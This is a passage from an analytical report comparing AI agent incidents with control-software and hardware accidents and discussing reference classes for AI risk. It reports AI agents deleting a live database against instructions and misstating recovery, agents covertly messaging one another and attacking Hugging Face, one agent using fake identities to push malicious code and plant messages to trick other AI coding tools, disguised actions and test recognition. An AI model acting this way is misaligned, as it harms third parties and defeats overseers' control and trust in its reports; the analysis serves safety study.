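This does not contradict the finding that variance dominates in long tasks, because a model making a rough estimate takes fewer steps and has fewer chances to go wrong. But repetition is also hardest to use in long tasks. Several attempts at an exam question can be averaged before anyone relies on the answer. An agent that has deleted a file or placed an order often can't undo the action, so Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world. Unless something else catches an error before it takes effect, even a mistake that the model would not repeat can do lasting harm.

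## Observation of deployed and tested AI systems

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the American company Replit deleted an application's live database, a mistake that good performance on other tasks could not have undone. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs a network for software founders, was building the application with the agent and had told it to change nothing more without his approval.

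Nothing stopped the agent from deleting the data. It told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling back the database. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from the ones agents use during development. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The public accounts include no earlier test results, so we can't tell from them whether anyone could have expected the failure.

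Two incidents a year later left much better records, because investigators could read what the agents had done and the reasoning they wrote while doing it.

### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

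METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the paper with a researcher from Redwood Research.

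The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to find answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted the flags.

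Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board.

Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. It would be a mistake to count them as 700 independent failures, because the copies shared whatever tendencies that training had produced and gave one another plans and assignments.

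Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had stopped the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. An alert about its own systems on 19 July led it to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI had seen several warnings. During training in May, agents had left messages for one another on a message board and reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board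 and, as at Knight Capital, nobody with the authority to act recognised what the warnings meant.

OpenAI considers the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It also says the agents ran without the safeguards in its products. In later preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Even that reduction may not be enough when agents run in such large numbers. If a behaviour occurs in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about ten cases in 10,000 runs.

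The outlier description is also less reassuring in light of OpenAI's own review. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model, and that the training had rewarded it in some cases. Although the combination of circumstances may have been rare, the model's tendency to cheat was not.

METR's investigators had six days on site. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had deliberately disguised some of their actions, apparently as small experiments. The main sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records agree with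 it, but the counts are estimates.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a different incident on 28 July 2026. It had asked agents to retrieve a flag from a simulated computer network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

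UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in ten of these runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

One agent took the most serious actions. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created several false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages intended to trick other people's AI coding tools into running malicious code.

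The maintainer refused the change. Separately, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and general network monitoring, rather than a system designed to watch the agents, had caught them. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

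Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its overall risk from misalignment as low in one version of its assessment and very low in another. It had made a stronger claim about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Redwood Research quotes as concluding that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". The incident does not refute the rating of Mythos 5, because a rating of overall risk is not a prediction about one cybersecurity test with the filters off. But it does show that a developer can give a model a low rating without anticipating conduct this serious.

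AISI had also relied on past experience. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

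Anthropic found four incidents in its own testing. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude could not find the fictional company and broke into the real site instead, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes.

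These cases show that an incident rate depends heavily on what counts as exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first found three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is a far lower rate, but many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system. In AISI's test, where the internet was open and the task was hard, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

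### Running the incident again

Investigators of the Therac-25 spent days trying to reproduce an overdose. AISI's researchers could restart the model from a point just before it submitted the malicious code, change what it knew, and see whether it did the same thing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, describe the method:

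1. On a long task, a program periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
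4. Separately, they stopped at the same point and asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said it would cause harm. For three of these models, the gap between what they said and what they did shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

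This matters for testing because Mythos 5 would have done well on a questionnaire about right and wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they had no access to its details.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, which was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that a monitor reading it might accept the excuse.

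The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges with different details to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
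| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 per cent | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 per cent | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1 per cent | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 per cent | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Outside the rules or harmful |
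| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because most of its runs reached the model's text limit before they were due to end.

The percentages also don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The scenarios started after repeated failure, when a model is most likely to look for another route, and the safety filters were off. A different simulation produced very different rates for two of the same models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 and 30 per cent with Mythos 5.1. The newer model did better in both sets of tests, but AISI's rate for it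 was 0.3 per cent. The tests measured different actions in different situations, so a forecaster who used one rate to predict the other could be wrong by a factor of 100.

### When a model recognises the test

The newer Claude models may have improved, or they may have noticed that AISI was testing them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues measured one form of it, the suspicion that a challenge was really a test of whether the model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often.

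XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. AISI's data don't separate the two explanations, because training and awareness both changed from one model to the next. AISI's caution is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the newer models would misbehave outside a test.

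Awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 may have been aware during the task in more than 2 per cent of cases, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct in 45 per cent of cases, but that may be too high because the question itself could have suggested the answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic figure of about 29 per cent of transcripts for Mythos Preview. The tests differed, so the drop from 29 to 2 per cent does not show that awareness declined.

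A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse than it would if it believed the situation was real, because it may conclude that nobody real will be hurt. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent. They were right, so their attack rates could overstate the danger in real use. But models also mistake real situations for simulations. In 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that models thought they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing that person as simulated.

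A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a safety estimate. Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without doing anything harmful. If the runs are independent and typical of real use, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below about 1 per cent. But suppose the model recognised 270 of the tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its usual tendencies. Only the other 30 runs then provide evidence about its unobserved behaviour, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. If the tester doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, the results give no reliable limit.

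The four older systems did not look for signs that they were being tested. The Therac-25 ran the same program whether a technician or a patient was in the room, and Ariane 5's inertial unit would have failed on the ground if engineers had tested it with the rocket's actual flight trajectory. Their tests were unrealistic, but engineers could fix that by reproducing the conditions that affected the program. If a model does look for signs of a test, those conditions include any detail that might reveal the test, and the tester may not know which details those are.

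Conventional software can recognise a test if somebody programs it to. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during those tests. The instructions for doing this were in the code and could be found there. An AI model can learn to recognise the signs of a test during training, without anybody writing such instructions.

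### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

Automated driving falls between conventional control software and AI agents. It relies largely on learned models to recognise other road users and predict their movements, and the program steers and brakes without a person approving each action. Automated driving also has a published measure of exposure, which the incidents above lack.

Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes the distance they travel. By the end of June 2025, its cars had covered about 96 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The company calculated that they had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 80 per cent fewer causing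 any injury.

The comparison group is human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, with crash rates based largely on police records. This is much fairer than using the national average, which includes country roads and motorways that the taxis rarely or never used. But people don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers estimate how many are missing. The result for serious injuries depends less on that estimate. Waymo staff made the comparison, although outsiders can check the crash reports.

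Even 96 million miles is too few to measure a death rate. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.26 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo also updates its software regularly, and under Littlewood's cautious approach the miles before the latest update would not count. That seems too strict for small updates, but adding up all the miles assumes that no update made the cars much less safe.

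A system can also have a good average safety record and a serious design fault. Cruise, a competitor owned mainly by General Motors, reported in 2023 that its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human drivers doing similar work. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

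Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, who was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to a crash. Like the rule that shut down Ariane 5's inertial units, the rule for pulling over was a sensible response to the event its designers had in mind. A million miles of driving had provided few chances, if any, to see what the car would do with a person trapped under it.

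### What incident databases count

For most AI systems, nobody publishes anything like Waymo's mileage, and the main records are lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, includes events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident more narrowly, as an event that leads to actual harm, such as an injury, a disruption of essential services or a violation of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm an "AI hazard".

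AISI's test would count as a near harm under the database's definition but might be only a hazard under the OECD's, because AISI found no resulting damage. Neither definition determines how many entries to make, so a researcher could record AISI's test as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or 700.

The database also lists the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, under the name of MCAS. MCAS was control software that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Anyone who compared the database's AI failures with accidents caused by control software would therefore have counted the same crashes in both groups.

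Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, drew on this database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. Use of AI was also growing quickly, and journalists were paying more attention to it. The database also includes fake videos and frauds in which the AI did what its user wanted. Researchers could therefore use the entries to find examples of a particular kind of failure, but not to tell whether it is becoming more likely per use.

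## Arguments for and against grouping AI with control software

The AI Incident Database lists the 737 MAX crashes alongside the failures of trained models. That makes sense if software that follows fixed rules and models that learn from data fail in similar ways. Writers who argue this mostly draw on system safety, a discipline that began in aviation and aerospace in the 1950s. It studies how machines, operators, managers and regulators together cause or prevent accidents.

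### The case from system safety

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work on conventional software to AI. One is that reliable software isn't necessarily safe. Leveson blamed requirements errors for most serious software accidents, and thought the worst problems arose when nobody understood what the software should do. Dobbe considers large language models a clear case of this, because developers often have no principled way to work out their safety requirements. Another example is crime-prediction software. Developers can correct the bias in its output, but if police already make too many arrests in some neighbourhoods, they may use the predictions to make still more. Those arrests then become data for the next version.

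A system can also be safe even if its parts are unreliable. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, points out that aviation copes with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, wants engineers to limit how the whole system behaves instead of concentrating on component reliability.

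Learned systems can also go out of date, much as Ariane 5's guidance software did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) describes a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital invested $62 million in the system, which took its recommendations from official guidelines and published studies. When American regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Doctors never trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

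AI and control software can both act before anyone corrects them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four things that determine whether people can step in: how soon an output takes effect, how much of the system's state they can see, how closely they watch it, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. Automated stock trading is hazardous because its outputs take effect almost at once. Operators also become less attentive, and less practised at taking over, as a machine does more of the work.

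The organisation around the software also matters. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from a bright sky, and its driver died in the crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Press coverage focused on what the cars had failed to recognise, but Raji and Dobbe emphasise the missing safeguards. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether their test drivers had been watching the road, but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe call Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash. Dobbe's chapter more carefully reports that the NTSB named the test driver's role as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

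Leveson sorts unsafe control into four kinds: a wrong action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and one that lasts too long or stops too soon. MCAS lowered the nose when it should have done nothing, and Knight's router kept sending orders after it should have stopped. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian fits as easily, since it pulled over when it should have stayed still. But these four kinds cover almost everything a controller can do wrong, so finding that AI failures fit them is only weak evidence that AI and control software are alike in a deeper way.

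*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to a published plan for keeping an AI system under control. The analysis identified causes of harm that a less structured one might miss. This suggests that the method transfers to AI, although preventing an accident is harder than finding a hazard on paper.

Most of this supports using the same safety methods for both technologies, which is a weaker claim than saying their accidents are equally frequent. Another of the seven lessons is that probabilities may be a poor way to understand risk. Dobbe also thinks AI systems are so flexible that it would be naive to expect the methods to carry over easily. By 2025 Dobbe had concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical jobs call for something simpler.

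### What changes when behaviour is learned

The main objection to the grouping is that engineers can trace a fault in control software to its code, but can't do the same for an AI model. They could find the Therac-25's faults by reading its program, and could have seen that the Ariane 5 number would not fit by comparing the conversion with the planned trajectory. An AI model's behaviour comes from a training process to which developers supply data and rewards, so no line of code explains why Mythos 5 attacked a real project.

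Dobbe accepts that nobody can properly inspect large generative models, but regards them as the extreme case of an old problem, which Leveson called the "curse of flexibility". Software developers face no physical limit like the one steel places on bridge builders, so they keep adding to a program until it is too complicated for them to understand. The two sides therefore agree that large models can't be properly inspected, but disagree about whether this makes AI a different kind of thing. For a reviewer, there is a large difference between these models and earlier control software. The consultant who inspected the Therac-25's code at least knew which functions to worry about, so AECL could protect those with hardware.

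Some cases fall between AI and conventional control software. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem in the 1970s and 1980s with controllers that adjusted their own settings. A controller could run steadily for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then settle down again. While it ran steadily, its input varied too little to keep its internal estimates accurate, so they drifted. The oscillation then supplied enough information to correct them. Designers couldn't predict this because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant.

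*Organizational Risks*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, describes another mixed case. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting responses when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped the run. The mistake was an ordinary coding error, but it was in the training program, and the model learned what the reversed reward favoured. *Organizational Risks* also mentions KataGo, a Go program far stronger than its human opponents until researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. KataGo supports the grouping in that learning had left a repeatable flaw that a long run of wins did not reveal.

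Evidence already described supports two of the other differences: a model's errors can vary between attempts at the same task, and a model can recognise that it is being tested. A third is that a learned agent may look for another way to finish a task when the permitted way fails. Williams and Yampolskiy account for this by rating systems from 0 to 3 on several scales. Conventional software gets 0 for autonomy, goal-seeking and potential to escape from confinement. Agents that learn by trial and reward get 2 for autonomy and goal-seeking, and advanced ones also get 2 for escape. At that level, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend treating the AI as a weak human adversary.

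They wrote this in 2021, when the AI Incident Database had 92 entries, and they thought the AI itself could be seen as a malicious actor in only two of them. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, bots on Wikipedia made competing edits. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was far more serious than either, so the early entries are a poor guide to what current agents do.

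### Insiders, organisations and rival species

If the important feature of AI is that it chooses its own methods, people may be a closer comparison than control software. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a human insider, such as an official who leaks secrets. American government definitions require only that an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that does harm, knowingly or not. An AI agent on a classified network can meet both conditions. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing such agents for their particular job, monitoring them continuously, and having further controls ready in case both fail.

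Pistillo and colleagues call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human risk, which goes too far. No employer has 700 copies of the same person, and investigators can't return a spy to the moment before the crime and change what the spy knew, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5. Pistillo and colleagues do add that misbehaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily occur in real use.

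*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the insider analogy "precise". It argues that the most dangerous insiders sincerely believe in a slightly wrong version of their organisation's aims, and so pass every security check. An AI agent could likewise learn the wrong aim in training and behave well until it meets unfamiliar conditions. The survey concludes that no evaluation before release can detect such an agent, but this follows from its definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. AISI's simulated challenges did expose some of this behaviour in Mythos 5, but AISI built them only after the incident.

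*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a more cautious comparison. It checked a safety argument for an AI at a company called RobotCorp against official guidance on human insiders, and found a scheming AI only "somewhat analogous" to such an insider. The check also showed that the argument omitted the possibility that an AI might influence an employee or help an outsider get into the company's systems. A count of what the AI did alone would leave out harm that people and AI can cause together.

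Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes also includes governments and corporations, and the arrival of a more intelligent species. The agents on OpenAI's message board gave one another plans and assignments, so an organisation is a reasonable match for them. An insider is a poor match because they had no authorised access to Hugging Face. The comparison with a species is most relevant to an AI that could maintain itself without people. None of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved such an AI, but the comparison may still be the right one for later systems. Control software has an advantage as a comparison for present systems because engineers have recorded its failures in detail.

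### Why hardware disasters remain useful

Some writers on AI risk still turn to disasters in nuclear power and spaceflight, mainly for what they show about severity and organisations. *Organizational Risks* discusses the 1986 explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The Chernobyl explosion contaminated large parts of Europe. The four main software cases killed about 350 people in total, so using only those would understate how bad an industrial accident can be.

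The harm an AI system could do depends partly on what people connect it to. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate potential damage from how much energy the system contains and how far people's use of the technology exceeds their understanding of it. Nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants are in their highest energy class. A model that only answers questions is in a much lower class, but the same model could control a chemical plant.

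The organisational lessons don't depend on the technology either. At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that an important valve was closed. Knight Capital's staff overlooked the warning emails for similarly mundane reasons. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and quickly affect one another. His theory covers chemical plants as well as reactors, and it doesn't require a part to break.

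*Organizational Risks* also uses these disasters to argue that accidents happen even without competitive pressure, since the space race had faded by 1986 and Chernobyl was a state project. This argument is less convincing, because an organisation can feel pressure to keep a schedule without having a rival, and the same text blames the Challenger disaster partly on a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety.

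Reactor engineers also had a well-established theory, which AI developers lack, so the accident rate of nuclear plants could be too low for AI even if everything else matched. Some of these disasters were also not hardware failures in the narrow sense. At Chernobyl, the reactor had design flaws and an unprepared night shift mishandled a safety test, which makes the accident more like the 737 MAX crashes than like a pump wearing out.

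### Six features compared

The hardware column in this table covers only random hardware failures, since a flawed reactor design behaves more like flawed software.

| Feature | Hardware accidents | Control software accidents | AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the fault | A part breaks or wears out | Mistakes in code, specification or installation | Training, often together with bad instructions or settings |
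| Repeatability | Varies between copies, at a rate engineers can measure | Usually exact once someone finds the trigger | Some errors recur in every run and others vary |
| Independence of copies | High, unless something disables them all | None when all copies receive the triggering input | Low for learned tendencies, higher for errors that vary |
| What testing reveals | The failure rate under the tested conditions | Faults that the tested conditions trigger | The same, provided the model doesn't behave differently in tests |
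| Time to intervene | Depends on the part and whether a spare takes over | From almost none to 45 minutes in the main cases | Almost none for one action, days for a long series |
| Response to correction | A replacement part restores that unit | The program follows its rule until someone disconnects or rewrites it | The model may comply, carry on or try another method |

One argument against the grouping is that the failures have different origins. The Therac-25's known faults were coding errors, Ariane 5 and MCAS had requirements errors, and Knight left old code on a server. For AI, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. But AISI's challenge also contained mistaken instructions, and Anthropic had accidentally left an internet connection open. An investigator who blamed only the training would miss these mistakes.

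The entries on repeatability are generalisations. The physicist in Tyler could produce an overdose at will once he typed fast enough, but nobody could recreate the second Yakima accident on the machine. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the same point and told it that the maintainer was real, it continued its attack in every run. It continued in only some runs across the more varied simulated challenges. Models' errors also become less consistent as tasks get longer.

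Ariane 5's identical inertial units failed together, and in experiments even separately written programs shared many failures. AI is harder to classify because a second attempt can correct errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a tendency that every copy learned in training.

**Testing.** For pumps and programs alike, a test is informative only about the conditions it includes. AI inherits this problem and adds evaluation awareness.

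Cases within a single column differ most in the time available to intervene. The overdose in Tyler took less than a second. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but could not tell which system was at fault. Replit's agent deleted a database before its user could object, while AISI's agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for three days before the institute stopped them. Williams and Yampolskiy's four conditions explain these failures to intervene better than speed does. AISI had plenty of time and could easily stop the runs, but nobody was watching them closely enough.

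Mechanics can correct a faulty sensor by replacing it, without changing the sensors on other aircraft, though the replacement may also be faulty, as it was on the Lion Air aircraft. A software fix changes every copy that receives it. The agent in AISI's test looked for a way around the people trying to stop it, inventing false identities and disguising what it had done. Neither a broken sensor nor a program like Knight's router does this. MCAS is the hardest case to place because it repeatedly acted against the pilots.

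### Was MCAS pursuing a goal?

The captain of the Lion Air flight that crashed countered MCAS more than 20 times, and each time it pushed the nose down again. According to the FAA's review, MCAS reset whenever the pilot released the trim switch. Without the pilot's corrections, it would have moved the stabiliser once and stopped. The repetition was a response to the switch, though in a person it would seem like determination to dive.

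HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation of the system in 2016 and concluded that it would be "no worse than single unintended activation", but the effect was deadly. A hazard analysis has to allow for the possibility that software following a fixed rule will wear down a crew, even though it has no aim.

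In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James proposed a way to tell purpose from mechanism. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. A frog under an upturned jar of water searches until it finds the rim and gets out. James took this ability to change methods while pursuing the same goal as the mark of a mind.

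MCAS behaved like the filings. When the Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, MCAS issued another command, but the stabiliser did not move. MCAS had no way to restore the power or lower the nose by other means, and it moved the stabiliser again only after the crew had apparently switched the motor back on. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash, cutting the power in the same way ended the problem. MCAS's program contained only one response to a high reading, and connecting it to more motors would not have added another. This answers the objection that the comparison with the frog is unfair because MCAS controlled a single motor and had no other method to choose.

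*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea more exact by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat controlling it would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. The same is true of MCAS. If mechanics had wired its motor backwards, it would have raised the nose whenever the reading was high, and kept doing so. Boeing's engineers, whose purpose it served, would have changed the design, as they eventually did after the crashes.

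Kenton and colleagues point out that a model trained by trial and reward usually fails this definition's test too once training ends, because its policy is frozen. The training process and the model together would pass. The trained model resembles MCAS in that much of its apparent purpose comes from whatever produced it. But Boeing's engineers chose and wrote MCAS's rule, whereas training can produce a tendency that no developer chose.

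More recent agents can also change their plans during a task, without retraining. AISI's replay of the attack gives some idea of what Mythos 5 responded to, though it was not designed to test Kenton and colleagues' definition. The model usually changed its behavior when explicitly told not to attack, but the prospect of harming a real person apparently had little influence. MCAS could not respond to either kind of information.

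MCAS and these agents respond differently when someone blocks their usual method. Boeing could have listed in advance everything that would stop MCAS, including the cutout switches and extending the flaps, and the list would have stayed correct as long as the program didn't change. OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages and attacked another company's systems when many of their tasks could not be done as instructed, so a list of blocked routes for such agents may be out of date by the next run. Cutting off access or stopping the runs ended the agents' activity in both 2026 incidents, but two successes are weak evidence about a more capable agent that expects to lose access and prepares for it.

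## What probability for AI the accident record can supply

To estimate the probability of an AI disaster, a forecaster who knows how closely AI resembles control software must still choose past cases, count them, and decide what to conclude if none of them ended in such a disaster. Freitas-Groff did this for six reference classes in 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt to do it for superhuman AI.

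### Six classes and two averages

Five of the classes yield an estimate of the chance of human extinction. The sixth, governments and corporations, yields only an estimate of the share of resources that a powerful new kind of agent might control. The estimates below cover a 50-year period, and the averages are weighted toward the figures that Freitas-Groff found more plausible.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Average | Reasons for doubt |
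|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67 per cent | 6.7 per cent | Species die out through hunting or disease, which may not apply to AI, and AI may differ in kind from any animal |
| Proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056 per cent | 0.005 per cent | AI could do more damage than an accident because it can act on purpose, but the threat is also more speculative |
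| Earlier inventions | Chance of extinction from a threatening invention | 0.6 to 6.3 per cent | 3.9 per cent | Which inventions seemed threatening is subjective, and the starting assumption largely determines the result |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1 per cent | 0.07 per cent | There are too few deaths on record to extrapolate from |
| Defective products | Share with a serious defect | Two in ten billion to 58.5 per cent | 2.3 per cent | Which defects count is a judgment, and they probably differ from misalignment |
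| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7 to 50 per cent | 20 per cent | It is hard to separate an organisation's resources from those of its members |

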